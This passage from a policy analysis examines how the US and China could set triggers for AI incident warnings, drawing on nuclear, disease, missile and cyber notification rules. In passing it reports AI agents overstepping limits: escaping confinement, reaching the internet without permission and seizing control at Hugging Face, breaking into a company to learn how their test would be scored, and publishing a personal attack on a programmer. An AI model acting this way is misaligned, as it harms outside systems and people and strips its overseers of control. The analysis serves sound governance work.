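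The condition on jurisdiction covers private companies as well as state facilities. It also avoids the problem that the British government's test exposed in Bessent's November wording, because under the convention's approach Britain, not the United States, would have had to give notice.

A state "may" give notice of nuclear accidents that fall outside the trigger. These would include an accident with a warhead, because nuclear weapons are not on the list of facilities and activities. The list does cover a submarine's reactor, since it includes any reactor "wherever located". The convention was not yet in force when the Soviet submarine K-219 sank, three weeks before it took effect, but Gorbachev proposed informing the IAEA anyway.

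States that disagree about whether one of them broke the rule can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but only after a year of failed talks. A ruling would come too late to help anyone in the path of a radioactive cloud. States can also opt out of this procedure, as Uzbekistan did in 2025, according to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

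The International Nuclear Event Scale, which dates from 1990 and is separate from the convention, grades events from 1 to 7. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials consider the effects on people and the environment, the failure of barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of safety equipment remained. An event in which every layer failed but nothing escaped can therefore still reach level 3. Near misses get a grade, as they do on Britain's cyber scale, but there is a limit on how high it can be.

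The scale helps officials explain an event to the public, but it would make a poor trigger for an urgent warning. Japan notified the IAEA about the Fukushima plant on 11 March 2011, the day of the earthquake and tsunami. Japanese regulators first rated the accident at level 4, then raised it to 5 after a week and to 7, the maximum, after a month. If the duty to warn had depended on reaching level 5, other governments could have waited a week for a notice they needed on the first day. Under the convention, a likely release that might cross a border was enough to require notification.

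### Disease: four questions and a list

The WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) bind nearly every country to report certain outbreaks and other health events to the World Health Organization (WHO). Annex 2 sets out how officials decide which ones, under the title *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*. It starts with four diseases that a country must always report: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. For any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

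1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on trade or travel?

A government must notify WHO if at least two of the answers are yes. Suppose thirty people in one town fall ill from a common bacterium in a cheese that the producer also exports. Nobody is likely to die, and such outbreaks happen every year, so the event is neither serious nor unusual. But people abroad may be eating the same cheese, and other countries may ban it, so the government must notify WHO.

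The rule is broad, since eleven of the sixteen possible sets of answers to its four yes-or-no questions contain at least two positives. The guidance broadens it further by letting inquiries from foreign officials or the international media justify a positive answer to the question on trade and travel. If officials reach fewer than two positives, they keep monitoring the event. An early draft of the instrument, PPHSN's *Proposed Draft Decision Instrument for Assessment of Public Health Emergencies* (2017), had them reassess the event if more information became available.

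Article 6, as the Council of the EU reproduces it, gives a country 24 hours to notify WHO, but the time runs from the country's assessment of the event, not from the first report of illness, so a slow assessment delays the notification. Under another annex, countries should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. In 2023, several governments, including those of the United States, India and Russia, proposed adding a 48-hour limit to Article 6 itself (WHO, 2023).

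According to the UK government, Britain's national contact point for WHO reports a case of a listed disease within 24 hours of confirming it, after getting approval from the health department. If staff strongly suspect the disease, they may discuss it with WHO before they have a laboratory result. For anything not on the list, the contact point makes an initial judgement with disease experts.

Officials don't always answer the four questions the same way. Haustein and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, gave ten invented events to the national contact points, and about three-quarters of them responded. Most officials thought six of the events should be reported, typically with about 80 per cent agreement. Agreement on the other four was only about 55 per cent. The officials were better at recognising events that an expert panel thought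 reportable than at ruling out the rest, so they tended to report too much.

WHO can cope with unnecessary reports more easily than two rival governments can. The rule probably also worked better in the exercise than it would in practice, because nobody's exports or career depended on the answers.

COVID-19 was a much harder test. By the end of December 2019, doctors in Wuhan had noticed a cluster of pneumonia cases with no known cause. Unlike SARS, the disease was not on the list that countries must always report, because it had no name yet. The four questions still covered it, because an unexplained cluster of severe pneumonia is serious and unusual. But WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a notice on the Wuhan health authority's website and from other public reports. It asked China for information on 1 January, and Chinese officials provided some on 3 January. Better questions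 would not have fixed this, because the existing ones already covered the outbreak.

### Rockets, hotlines and cyber incidents

A warning can also fail after a government has sent it. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway. Russia's early-warning system classed it as a combat missile, even though Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before.

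In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the date, the launch area and where it would come down (Russian Life, 2009). That trigger requires no judgement, since officials know whether they are launching such a missile. It did not cover a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American submarine-launched Trident on radar, and no other treaty between the two countries did either.

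Norway gave notice on its own initiative, in a letter dated 21 December 1994 to embassies in Oslo. The letter named the rocket type and gave a launch window of almost four weeks. It listed the areas where each stage would fall, so ships could avoid them, and said no reply was necessary. It didn't mention that the rocket was much larger than anything launched from the site before, or that it might look like a missile. The radar crews weren't expecting the rocket. Either the letter got lost in the Russian bureaucracy or someone registered it without seeing why this launch was different.

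Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of how dangerous the alert was. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, and President Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, rates the danger at about three out of ten. He doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He also says that Russia's system isn't designed to launch in response to a single missile, and that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory.

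Podvig's account is more convincing because it explains how the system works and because Russian commanders had reasons to exaggerate. But even if the danger was small, the notice Norway gave a month early did not reach the people who needed it. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, argued in a 1997 memo for PONARS Eurasia that Norway could safely launch another such rocket. He thought better advance notice and rules for certain kinds of civilian launch would help further. An equivalent AI rule would require the notifying government to describe how the event might look to the other side, for example that the intruder's activity may resemble military hacking.

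Hotlines have a patchier record, because having one doesn't oblige a government to call or answer. Moscow and Washington set theirs up in 1963 and first used it in 1967, during the Six-Day War, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing with the authority to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. Its defence ministry said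 the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Both times, the line was least useful when the two governments were angry with each other, presumably when they needed it most. A trigger alone probably would not have changed this. A written duty to acknowledge an alert might have helped a little, because Beijing could have answered without seeming to accept the American version of events.

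The closest precedent for an AI channel is a set of measures that the American and Russian presidents announced in June 2013 for incidents involving computer networks. Besides exchanges of technical information about threats, they created two ways for the governments to contact each other:

- Either side could use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that both countries staff around the clock, to make formal inquiries about "cybersecurity incidents of national concern", in the words that Arms Control Law's *Call Me, Maybe* (2013) quotes.
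- Senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin could use a direct line for "potentially dangerous situations arising from events that may carry security threats", according to the joint statement published by the White House (2013).

Neither phrase creates a duty to report anything. The American Foreign Policy Council says the direct line would allow the US cybersecurity coordinator to call his counterpart in Moscow if an incident was ambiguous. The centres' founding protocol of 1987, reproduced in a United Nations document, already let each side send extra communications at its own discretion "as a display of good will".

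In the best-known call about hacking, in October 2016, President Obama used the Washington-Moscow hotline to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the US election, according to Russia Matters. The 2013 measures were meant mainly to prevent misunderstandings, but Obama used the call to accuse a suspected attacker. Governments could easily use an AI channel in the same way, to complain about each other's models rather than to report their own failures.

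### Choices in writing a trigger

| Rule | What sets it off | Effect required | Duty or option | Who can question the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 nuclear weapons agreement | General descriptions of incidents | Possible risk of nuclear war | Duty, with an option for other nuclear incidents | The other party, through consultation |
| 1986 nuclear accident convention | A listed activity plus conditions | Actual or possible release across a border | Duty, with an option for other accidents | An arbitrator or international court, unless the state opted out |
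| International Health Regulations | Four listed diseases, or two positive answers to four questions | Possible international emergency | Duty | WHO, which can ask for verification |
| 1988 missile launch agreement | Any launch of a listed missile | None | Duty | The other party, whose sensors may detect the launch |
| 2013 cyber measures | General description of dangerous situations | Possible security threat | Option | Nobody |

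A list is faster to apply than a set of questions and leaves less to argue about. But people write lists from past events, so a list can miss new kinds of incident. SARS was on the health list because it had already happened, and the 1988 agreement named the missiles that both sides already feared. A list of AI incidents drawn up in 2025 might well have left out hundreds of agents breaking into a company to learn how their test would be scored. Questions can cover something new, though officials may disagree on the answers, as the invented outbreaks showed. The health regulations combine the two, so officials can report the clearest cases without debate and use their judgement for the rest. This combination seems the best model for AI.

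Governments that write notification rules have mostly accepted possible harm as a reason to warn. The nuclear and health rules use words such as "may", "could" and "likely", whereas several domestic AI rules require notice only after a death or an injury. The difference makes sense, because a warning that arrives after the radioactive cloud or the virus is of little use to a neighbouring country. Warning of possible harm does lead to more false alarms, but the health regulations limit the damage these do by separating the report from the verdict. A country reports an event that "may constitute" an international emergency, and WHO's director-general decides later whether it is one, so the country can report without conceding that the event is an emergency. Two governments with no neutral body between them could get part of the same benefit by agreeing that giving notice is not an admission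 of fault or serious harm.

A duty to notify is worth having even though states sometimes ignore it. An official who wants to warn a rival can point to the treaty when colleagues object, and the other government has firmer grounds for complaint if no warning comes. The duty has to be narrow, though, because a government that must report everything will either stop complying or bury the important notices among trivial ones. The 1971 and 1986 agreements require notice of the gravest events and permit it for the rest. Governments can talk without this permission, but including it shows officials that a voluntary call is normal and not a sign of panic. As K-219 showed, a government may make such a call when it wants good relations, but nobody should rely on one in a crisis.

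Leaving each government to judge its own incidents is simple, but it gives governments an easy excuse not to notify. Review by a court would be fairer, but under the 1986 convention a case can't start until a year of talks has failed. A request for verification, such as WHO's to China, is a quicker check that can begin within a day, and even a poor answer gives the requester some information. But WHO could make its request only because it had seen a sign of the outbreak from outside.

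### Where the comparison with AI fails

Radiation, disease and missiles all leave signs that other countries can detect. Swedish instruments picked up Chernobyl, public reports alerted WHO to the pneumonia in Wuhan, and radar tracked the Norwegian rocket. The 1986 convention provides for the IAEA to help certain countries look into building radiation monitors if they have no nuclear activities themselves and border a nuclear state that hasn't joined. If a government hides an accident, there is a good chance its neighbours will find out, so it has a reason to warn them first.

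An AI incident inside a company may leave no such sign. OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet without permission in May 2026, and no foreign government could have detected this from outside. When agents attacked Hugging Face, the company could see the damage but did not know whose agents they were. Other states are therefore least able to check for early failures inside a company, when a warning would be most useful. A duty to report these failures would rest almost entirely on trust, unless governments found another way to verify them.

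The responsible government may not know about an incident either. The Soviet state ran its own reactors and submarines, and regulators elsewhere license every nuclear plant and know where it is. The US government had no comparable knowledge of OpenAI's tests. An AI treaty could copy the convention's language about companies under a state's jurisdiction, but the US government can't "forthwith" report an incident that the company hasn't noticed or hasn't told it about.

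Deciding whom to warn is also harder with an AI agent. Wind and distance limit which countries a radioactive release may physically affect, so the convention can direct notice to those countries. An agent with internet access could reach computers in any country, though in most incidents it would reach very few. If "may be affected" kept its ordinary meaning, a government would have to warn nearly every country about a minor intrusion. A better test would use what investigators can observe, such as the networks the agent has entered or holds passwords for.

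The older deadlines don't suit AI incidents well. An outbreak usually grows over days or weeks, so reporting it within 24 hours of an assessment may be soon enough. OpenAI's agents took control at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours. Under the timetable that several countries proposed for disease, a government could take two days to assess such an intrusion and another day to report it. Its warning would then arrive more than two days after the agents had taken control.

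## Which triggers have been proposed for AI incidents, and do they catch the right ones?

Paul Triolo, who works on China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA after the September 2026 summit that a likely trigger for the US-China channel is an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. An official could apply this trigger early, before anyone has assessed the damage or worked out what the agent was trying to do. Hugging Face, for example, concluded that its intruder was an AI agent well before anyone knew whose it was.

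Triolo's trigger sets no minimum size for an incident, so an agent that guesses the password to a hobbyist's blog would meet it. Read literally, it also covers an American agent that breaks into an American company. It leaves out people who hack with AI's help, who make up half of Bessent's list. But Triolo was talking to a reporter rather than drafting a treaty, and he said both governments would first need domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents, and then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

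Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Few officials would object to a warning about such an incident, but the warning would come only after the hospital had closed. Two ministries could also interpret "serious" very differently.

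Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks, which helps officials choose whom to call but not judge whether an event is serious enough to raise. She sets one threshold, for incidents that affect nuclear command-and-control systems or similarly critical infrastructure. In those cases, she thinks communication should quickly reach the two countries' leaders.

The two governments could also agree on a definition before they agree on a rule. Shortly before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged them to define a "genuine security threat" from advanced AI in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The phrase comes from a post by CCTV, China's state broadcaster, which wanted to separate such threats from "merely technological competition". A shared definition might keep quarrels over chip exports, or over Chinese companies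 copying American models, out of safety talks. The think tank recommends starting with a narrow definition and widening it over time.

It would use the definition, though, to decide when the two countries should slow down AI development. For urgent warnings it proposes a separate "AI red phone", but doesn't specify what counts as urgent. Slowing an industry is far more disruptive than making a phone call, so a threshold suited to slowing development would be much too high for urgent warnings.

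*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes the lowest threshold. It recommends using a technical channel as soon as a foreign connection to an incident seems plausible, and before anyone publicly assigns blame. Most serious hacking has a plausible foreign connection, so such a channel would be used often.

### An eight-step test

The most detailed proposal is by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Five of the six authors belong to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and the sixth, Caio Machado, to The Future Society, which also works on AI policy. They reviewed how public health, nuclear safety, finance, cybersecurity and disaster agencies decide whether to raise an incident. They started with 27 candidate features and kept those that recurred across several of these fields. The Hugging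 Face attack is a useful check on their framework because it came three months after the framework's release in April 2026.

The authors want international action only where a purely national response is insufficient. Officials work through these questions in order:

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? If the evidence is weak, officials keep the case open and look for more.
2. Do existing rules exclude the system, for example because it is military?
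3. Has one of three especially dangerous things happened? They are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer lacking "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" a system. Any of them means escalating at once, even if nobody has been hurt.
4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, officials assess them together.
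5. Has the harm reached level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has the incident harmed two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that other countries must help to stop? If so, escalate.
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that has consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that could have been severe, caused by a weakness that other developers' systems may share? If so, send an alert.

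Officials discard anything that gets through all eight questions. Here, "escalate" means to seek international coordination, and "alert" means to share information or offer help.

The third question resembles the list of diseases that countries must always report to WHO. The paper gives three conditions that together justify acting before harm appears: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no one party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a company may know that someone has stolen its model but never find out what the thief did with it. That possibility is a good argument against California's rule, which makes such a theft reportable only after it has led to harm.

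The paper measures permanent damage as *D*, the share of the earlier state of affairs that nobody can recover. It runs from 0 (everything is recoverable) to 1 (nothing is). The paper estimates *D* separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology, and restoring public institutions and trust. If control can't be regained, the paper also sets *D* to 1 for the technology and the institutions.

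Officials rarely know *D* on the first day, so under the proposal they use the worst value consistent with the first report. If ransomware locks a hospital's records and nobody knows whether the backups survived, the technical *D* starts at 1. If staff restore 95 per cent of the records two days later, it falls to 0.05. Starting high avoids losing the hours when a response could still work, but it brings back the problem of speculation, since many first reports are consistent with something terrible. The proposal limits this problem somewhat by requiring officials to base the estimate on what the first report contains and to consider whether the permanent damage affects other countries.

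Two of the flowchart's steps fit poorly with the paper's stated purpose. Level 4 harm is enough to escalate even when all of it happens in one country. If a hospital's own AI system gave fatal drug doses to sixty patients in Ohio, American officials would have to seek international coordination even though they could switch the system off themselves. A shorter version of the paper also requires the harm to spread across borders, which makes more sense.

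The sixth question, by contrast, catches too much, because any confirmed harm in two countries is enough, however small. A chatbot that leaked one customer's address in France and another's in Spain would qualify. A government that applied the question literally to every popular AI product would escalate constantly.

### Ten incidents

The authors ran ten incidents through the framework, asking at each step what evidence would have been available:

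- Five escalated. They were the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, a flood of sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a Russian effort to plant false stories where AI companies would collect them as training data.
- Two led to alerts. One was an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. The other was an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.
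- Officials would have discarded three. They were an alleged poison plot in India with no established link to AI, Israel's use of AI to select military targets, and a school shooting in Canada, before which OpenAI had flagged the attacker's violent chats but allegedly had not told the police.

The test can't show how many of these results were right, though it is better evidence of where a careful user gets stuck. The same people wrote the framework and judged the outcomes, with no independent list of correct answers to compare them with. They also chose ten notable cases, so the test shows almost nothing about how the framework would handle the hundreds of trivial incidents an official would see in between.

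Changing a single fact often changed the result. At Moltbook, security researchers reached about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in less than three minutes, and the company secured the database within hours. The paper rated this an alert, but the same weakness would have led to escalation if someone had used the tokens to make financial transactions. The poison plot would have escalated immediately if investigators had confirmed that an AI model helped to make ricin. The evidence for that would be in the suspect's chat history, which officials might not obtain for weeks. The paper raises the possibility of a "hold for investigation" status for such cases, which seems better than discarding them.

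By the paper's estimate, the Israeli case was probably the most severe of the ten, but it failed at the second question. The paper applies the military exclusions in existing rules and proposes none of its own. It also suggests a "refer out" route for grave military incidents. Washington and Beijing would need a similar route, since they plan a separate crisis line for their militaries.

### Where the definitions are weakest

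*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a May 2026 summary of the project by Schwab, Gomez and colleagues, identifies manipulation, psychological harm and loss of control as the areas with the largest gaps in definition. Triggers can test only for what people have defined, so they tend to favour familiar harms such as deaths and financial losses.

The Grok case shows how difficult it is to rate manipulation and psychological harm. At its peak, the tool produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images of real people an hour, and regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations. One image might rate level 2 or 3. The images together rate level 4 or 5 in one part of the paper, but only level 3 in the detailed results, where the spread across borders causes the escalation. The paper attributes the difficulty to a scale designed for tangible damage. An incident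 can reach level 3 for privacy, human rights and toxic content at once, but the scale has no way to add these up. It also doesn't rate an image of a child as worse than one of an adult.

It is also hard to establish that AI caused psychological harm. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 people who use ChatGPT each week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, but nobody can tell from one person's conversations what would have happened without the chatbot. One proposal is to look for patterns of use that come with more harm than normal, as epidemiologists often do with such questions.

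Governments could leave both areas out of a first agreement, since neither was on Bessent's list. They can't leave out loss of control, but the framework's wording on it is hard to apply. The framework classes the agent that attacked the programmer as not meeting the third question, because its developer could still intervene. But nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so it is unclear who could have intervened. As with the EU's code, it is also unclear whether losing just one of the listed abilities is enough. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has observed that people in China also use many different definitions of loss of control, according to the Center for American Progress.

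The most useful word in the question is "confirmed", because it requires the developer to show that it can stop the system. The usual temptation is to assume that it can until something proves otherwise.

The vagueness of "serious" harm in Chan's trigger is easier to fix, because the term can be defined with numbers. California's definition of a catastrophe sets its numbers so high that few incidents will reach them, and the EU AI Act leaves "serious" largely to judgement. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms. Its thresholds for a major failure include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in two or more member states and a cost above €100,000. A foreign ministry would want higher thresholds, but officials can check such figures within a day or two.

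### Three cases under each trigger

The Hugging Face attack and GTG-1002 are real, but the third case is hypothetical. Suppose a criminal group outside the United States and China uses a freely downloadable Chinese model to write ransomware. Its members then break into one American and one Chinese hospital themselves. Both hospitals cancel operations for three days, and nobody dies.

The results in the table are illustrations. They come from applying the published wording to the cases, except for the GTG-1002 result in the last row, which is the authors' own.

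| Trigger | OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | GTG-1002 | Invented hospital ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorised access by an autonomous agent | Yes | Depends on whether an agent is "autonomous" when people make the main decisions | No, people broke in |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Unclear, because the value of stolen information is hard to estimate | Yes |
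| Sisson: leaders talk if the incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure | Accident, no call between leaders | Deliberate attack, probably no call | Deliberate attack, a call only if hospitals are critical enough |
| Center for American Progress: a "genuine security threat" | Probably, though undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*: a plausible foreign connection | Plausible while the attacker was unknown | Yes | Yes |
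| Gomez and colleagues: eight questions | Escalate while control was unconfirmed, perhaps an alert later | Escalate | Escalate |

The Hugging Face attack and the ransomware each meet only one of the two triggers proposed by Triolo and Chan. An agreement that required notice when either trigger was met would cover both incidents, but whether it covered GTG-1002 would still be open to dispute.

The eight questions give different results for the Hugging Face incident depending on the date. By 8 July 2026, OpenAI's attempt to confine its agents had failed. An official who knew this should have concluded that the company lacked confirmed control, and escalated before the attack on Hugging Face began. By the end of the month, OpenAI had shut the agents down, so the third question no longer applied. The most likely result would then be an alert about a near miss, unless investigators found harm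 in a second country. The framework does well here because a warning would have been most useful in early July. But officials can't answer the third question without facts from the company, and OpenAI did not yet understand what its agents were doing.

GTG-1002 met the framework's criteria for escalation because it was rated level 4 for compromising critical infrastructure in several countries. That rating relies on Anthropic's own account. Even if the rating is correct, the framework gives no guidance on which government to contact. Anthropic believes a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, so a message from Washington to Beijing about the campaign would have been an accusation, whichever trigger prompted it.

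The ransomware incident is escalated because it did harm in two countries, and it would have been escalated even if each hospital had lost its booking system for only five minutes.

### What a low threshold costs

Nobody has measured how often any of these triggers would be wrong, but a hypothetical example shows how false alerts can outnumber useful ones. Suppose a government learns of 1,000 AI incidents in a year, 10 of which deserve notice to another government. A low threshold catches 90 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. The government then sends 9 useful alerts and about 50 false ones, or more than one alert a week in total. Although the trigger sounds accurate, only about 15 per cent of its alerts deserve attention, because minor incidents far outnumber important ones.

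Raising the threshold reduces both correct and false alerts. For example, a middle threshold might catch 80 per cent of the important incidents and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the rest, while a high one might catch 50 per cent and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent.

| Threshold | Important incidents caught | Important incidents missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that deserve notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
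| Low | 9 | 1 | About 50 | 15% |
| Middle | 8 | 2 | About 10 | 45% |
| High | 5 | 5 | About 1 | 83% |

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an important incident than to send a false alert. Moving from the low threshold to the middle one means missing one more important incident but avoiding about 40 false alerts, which is worthwhile unless a miss is more than 40 times as bad as a false alert. Moving from middle to high means missing three more important incidents and avoiding only about nine false alerts, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than three times as bad. Few people would consider a miss so minor when hospitals or power grids are at stake, so the middle threshold looks best with these numbers.

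The calculation treats every false alert as equally harmful, which probably makes the low threshold look better than it is. The first few false alerts in a year might only take up some of the other side's staff time. By the fiftieth, the duty officer may have stopped reading alerts carefully, and would then miss some of the nine useful ones.

The result also depends heavily on what share of incidents deserve notice. If only one in 1,000 did, fewer than 2 per cent of the low threshold's alerts would be useful. Governments don't know that share for AI, so they would do well to treat any first threshold as provisional and review together after a year which alerts were worth sending.

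Better information can reduce both false alarms and missed incidents without a change in the threshold. An official who waits a day for the developer's logs will make fewer mistakes than one who relies on the victim's first report. But agents can do their damage in less than a day, as they did at Hugging Face, so waiting can do more harm than the mistakes it prevents.

### Small incidents that matter together

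Suppose forty clinics in several cities each lose their appointment system for an hour, and all of them use the same AI agent for scheduling. One such outage would not interest a foreign ministry, but forty suggest a fault in the agent that could affect every clinic using it, including clinics abroad.

Gomez and colleagues deal with this in their fourth question, which groups incidents by three kinds of shared cause. Each kind has its own time limit:

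- a shared technical component, such as the same model or training data, within about 30 days
- a similar setting or group of users, within about 60 days
- the same behaviour appearing independently in different models, within about 90 days

The time limits are longer where a pattern takes longer to notice. A developer can find a fault in its own model fairly quickly, but only a body with reports from many companies could spot the same behaviour in different models. No existing body has the necessary data.

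Events in the summer of 2026 provide a test of these triggers. In incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, agents went beyond a hacking exercise and acted against real systems. These incidents would have formed a cluster of the third kind if anyone had seen them together. But Anthropic looked for its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its earliest dated from April, so some may already have passed the 90-day limit when Anthropic found them.

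The same thing happened with the Russian influence campaign, where analysts linked incidents months or years after they occurred. The paper acknowledges that the framework has no way to reopen an expired period, and that it groups incidents by the systems involved, whereas a common adversary linked the incidents in this campaign. Three of the four incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's records. Intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors found the connection. Developers would find it equally hard to detect a gang that used a different model for each attack, so a trigger for non-state hackers needs to include a shared attacker as a fourth kind of cause.

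Another gap is that the framework assesses a cluster of incidents by adding up their harm. That works for forty clinics, but it doesn't work for a series of near misses, whose total harm is zero however many there are. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face, and as far as the published accounts show, no outsider had been hurt on any of those occasions. The signs mattered because they kept recurring and the company's attempts to fix the problem weren't working. A trigger could cover repeated failures directly, for example by requiring notice when agents escape the same controls again after a repair.

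The right response also depends on why several agents go wrong together. The paper's appendix distinguishes agents that share a flaw, agents that one person or system directs, and agents that influence one another. If the agents share a flaw, the developer may be able to fix it once for all of them. If a person or system is directing them, the response can focus on stopping that person or system. Agents that coordinate among themselves, as OpenAI's did through their message board, may have no single point of failure, so the operator may have to shut them all down. An alert that identified the type would give the other government a much better idea of what to do.

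Some harms are ongoing rather than distinct incidents. The paper calls these "standing conditions", and its main example is the steady psychological harm to a small share of chatbot users. Such harms would always meet a criterion based on spread across borders, so officials would either escalate constantly or learn to ignore the criterion. Banks face the same difficulty with constant fraud. They set a normal level and raise the alarm when losses rise too far above it.

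Criminal hacking resembles fraud in this respect, although the authors don't apply the idea to it. Neither the US nor the Chinese government would want a message about every ransomware attack that involved a chatbot. A sudden rise in attacks might warrant a message, for example if the number of hospitals that unskilled attackers broke into with AI tripled in a month. The two governments would first have to count such attacks in the same way, which they don't do now.

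### More than one possible response

The trade-off between missed incidents and false alerts is harsher if a government can only call the other government or stay silent. With more options, it can choose a lower-level response when the evidence is weak. It might log an incident internally and include it in a periodic summary, notify the other government's technical staff, consult them about a joint response, or arrange a call between leaders.

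Suppose an incident that passes only the low threshold goes into the log, one that passes the middle threshold leads to a notice, and one that passes the high threshold leads to consultation.

| Response | Important incidents | Unimportant incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | 5 | About 1 |
| Notify | 3 | About 9 |
| Log only | 1 | About 40 |
| Nothing | 1 | About 940 |

The other government still hears promptly about eight of the ten important incidents, and a ninth is on record in case it gets worse. Around 40 of the 50 false alarms are not sent abroad as urgent messages. A call between leaders doesn't belong on the same scale, because whether one is justified depends on the kind of system affected, as Sisson suggests. There might be no such calls in most years.

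The triggers from earlier in this section fit different responses. An agent's unauthorised access to a minor website could go into the log. A notice would be justified if the agent has entered the other country's networks or holds passwords to them, or if its developer can't confirm that it can stop the agent. Consultation makes sense when one country can't contain the incident without the other's help, for example when an agent is running on servers in both. This is only one possible arrangement, but it uses Triolo's trigger without overloading the channel, and countries don't have to wait for the serious harm that Chan's trigger requires.

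The framework already distinguishes escalating from alerting, and it recommends starting from the worst plausible estimate. With graded responses, two rival governments could instead start with what they can do quickly and do more as they learn the facts. They could share a short technical notice on the first evening without either government committing to the view that the incident is grave.

Grading incidents has its own drawback, because officials can argue over each boundary between grades and use it as a reason not to escalate further. A government that wants to hide an embarrassing incident can log it and claim to have followed the rules. Incidents that meet any of the three conditions in the framework's third question would be harder to hide if both governments agreed in advance that logging them was not enough.

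## How would an alert reach another government, and why might it be withheld or disbelieved?

A trigger defines when a government should send an alert, but several people have to act before the alert can help another country. Someone at a company has to notice what an agent is doing and report it to the national government. An official there has to judge how serious it is, and a duty officer has to reach a counterpart in the other country who can use the information. In the most serious cases, ministers or leaders then have to talk to each other.

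### From the company to the other capital

Detection depends on the company watching its agents while they work. In October 2026 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this had let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government about a new intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. That is much faster than the company managed in the summer, but too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where agents gained control in under 13 hours.

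The company also has to know which office to call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies or pairs of agencies with some role in governing advanced AI. None is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or talking with China about reducing risk, and responsibility is similarly unclear in Beijing. In Washington, the company would most likely call the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, describes as the government's main point of contact with the leading developers. CAISI has agreements to test these developers' models before release, but the agreements don't by themselves require a company to report an incident involving an agent it uses internally.

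Grading the report requires someone who can read an agent's records and someone with the authority to contact a foreign government, and these are rarely the same person. Xiao (2026) calls this an "expertise-authority gap" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge, while governments have the power to act in a crisis.

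The duty officer sending an alert needs a line that someone will answer. Elmgren and Koh point out that a call on the Defense Telephone Link between the American and Chinese militaries takes 48 hours' notice to set up, and that existing lines lack specialists who could judge the significance of an AI incident. Triolo told VOA that the new channel would probably need its own technical staff. They would have to work in shifts and acknowledge each message so that the sender knows a person has read it. Few alerts should go beyond these staff to the leaders. Sisson would bring in leaders for incidents involving nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, and most incidents involve neither.

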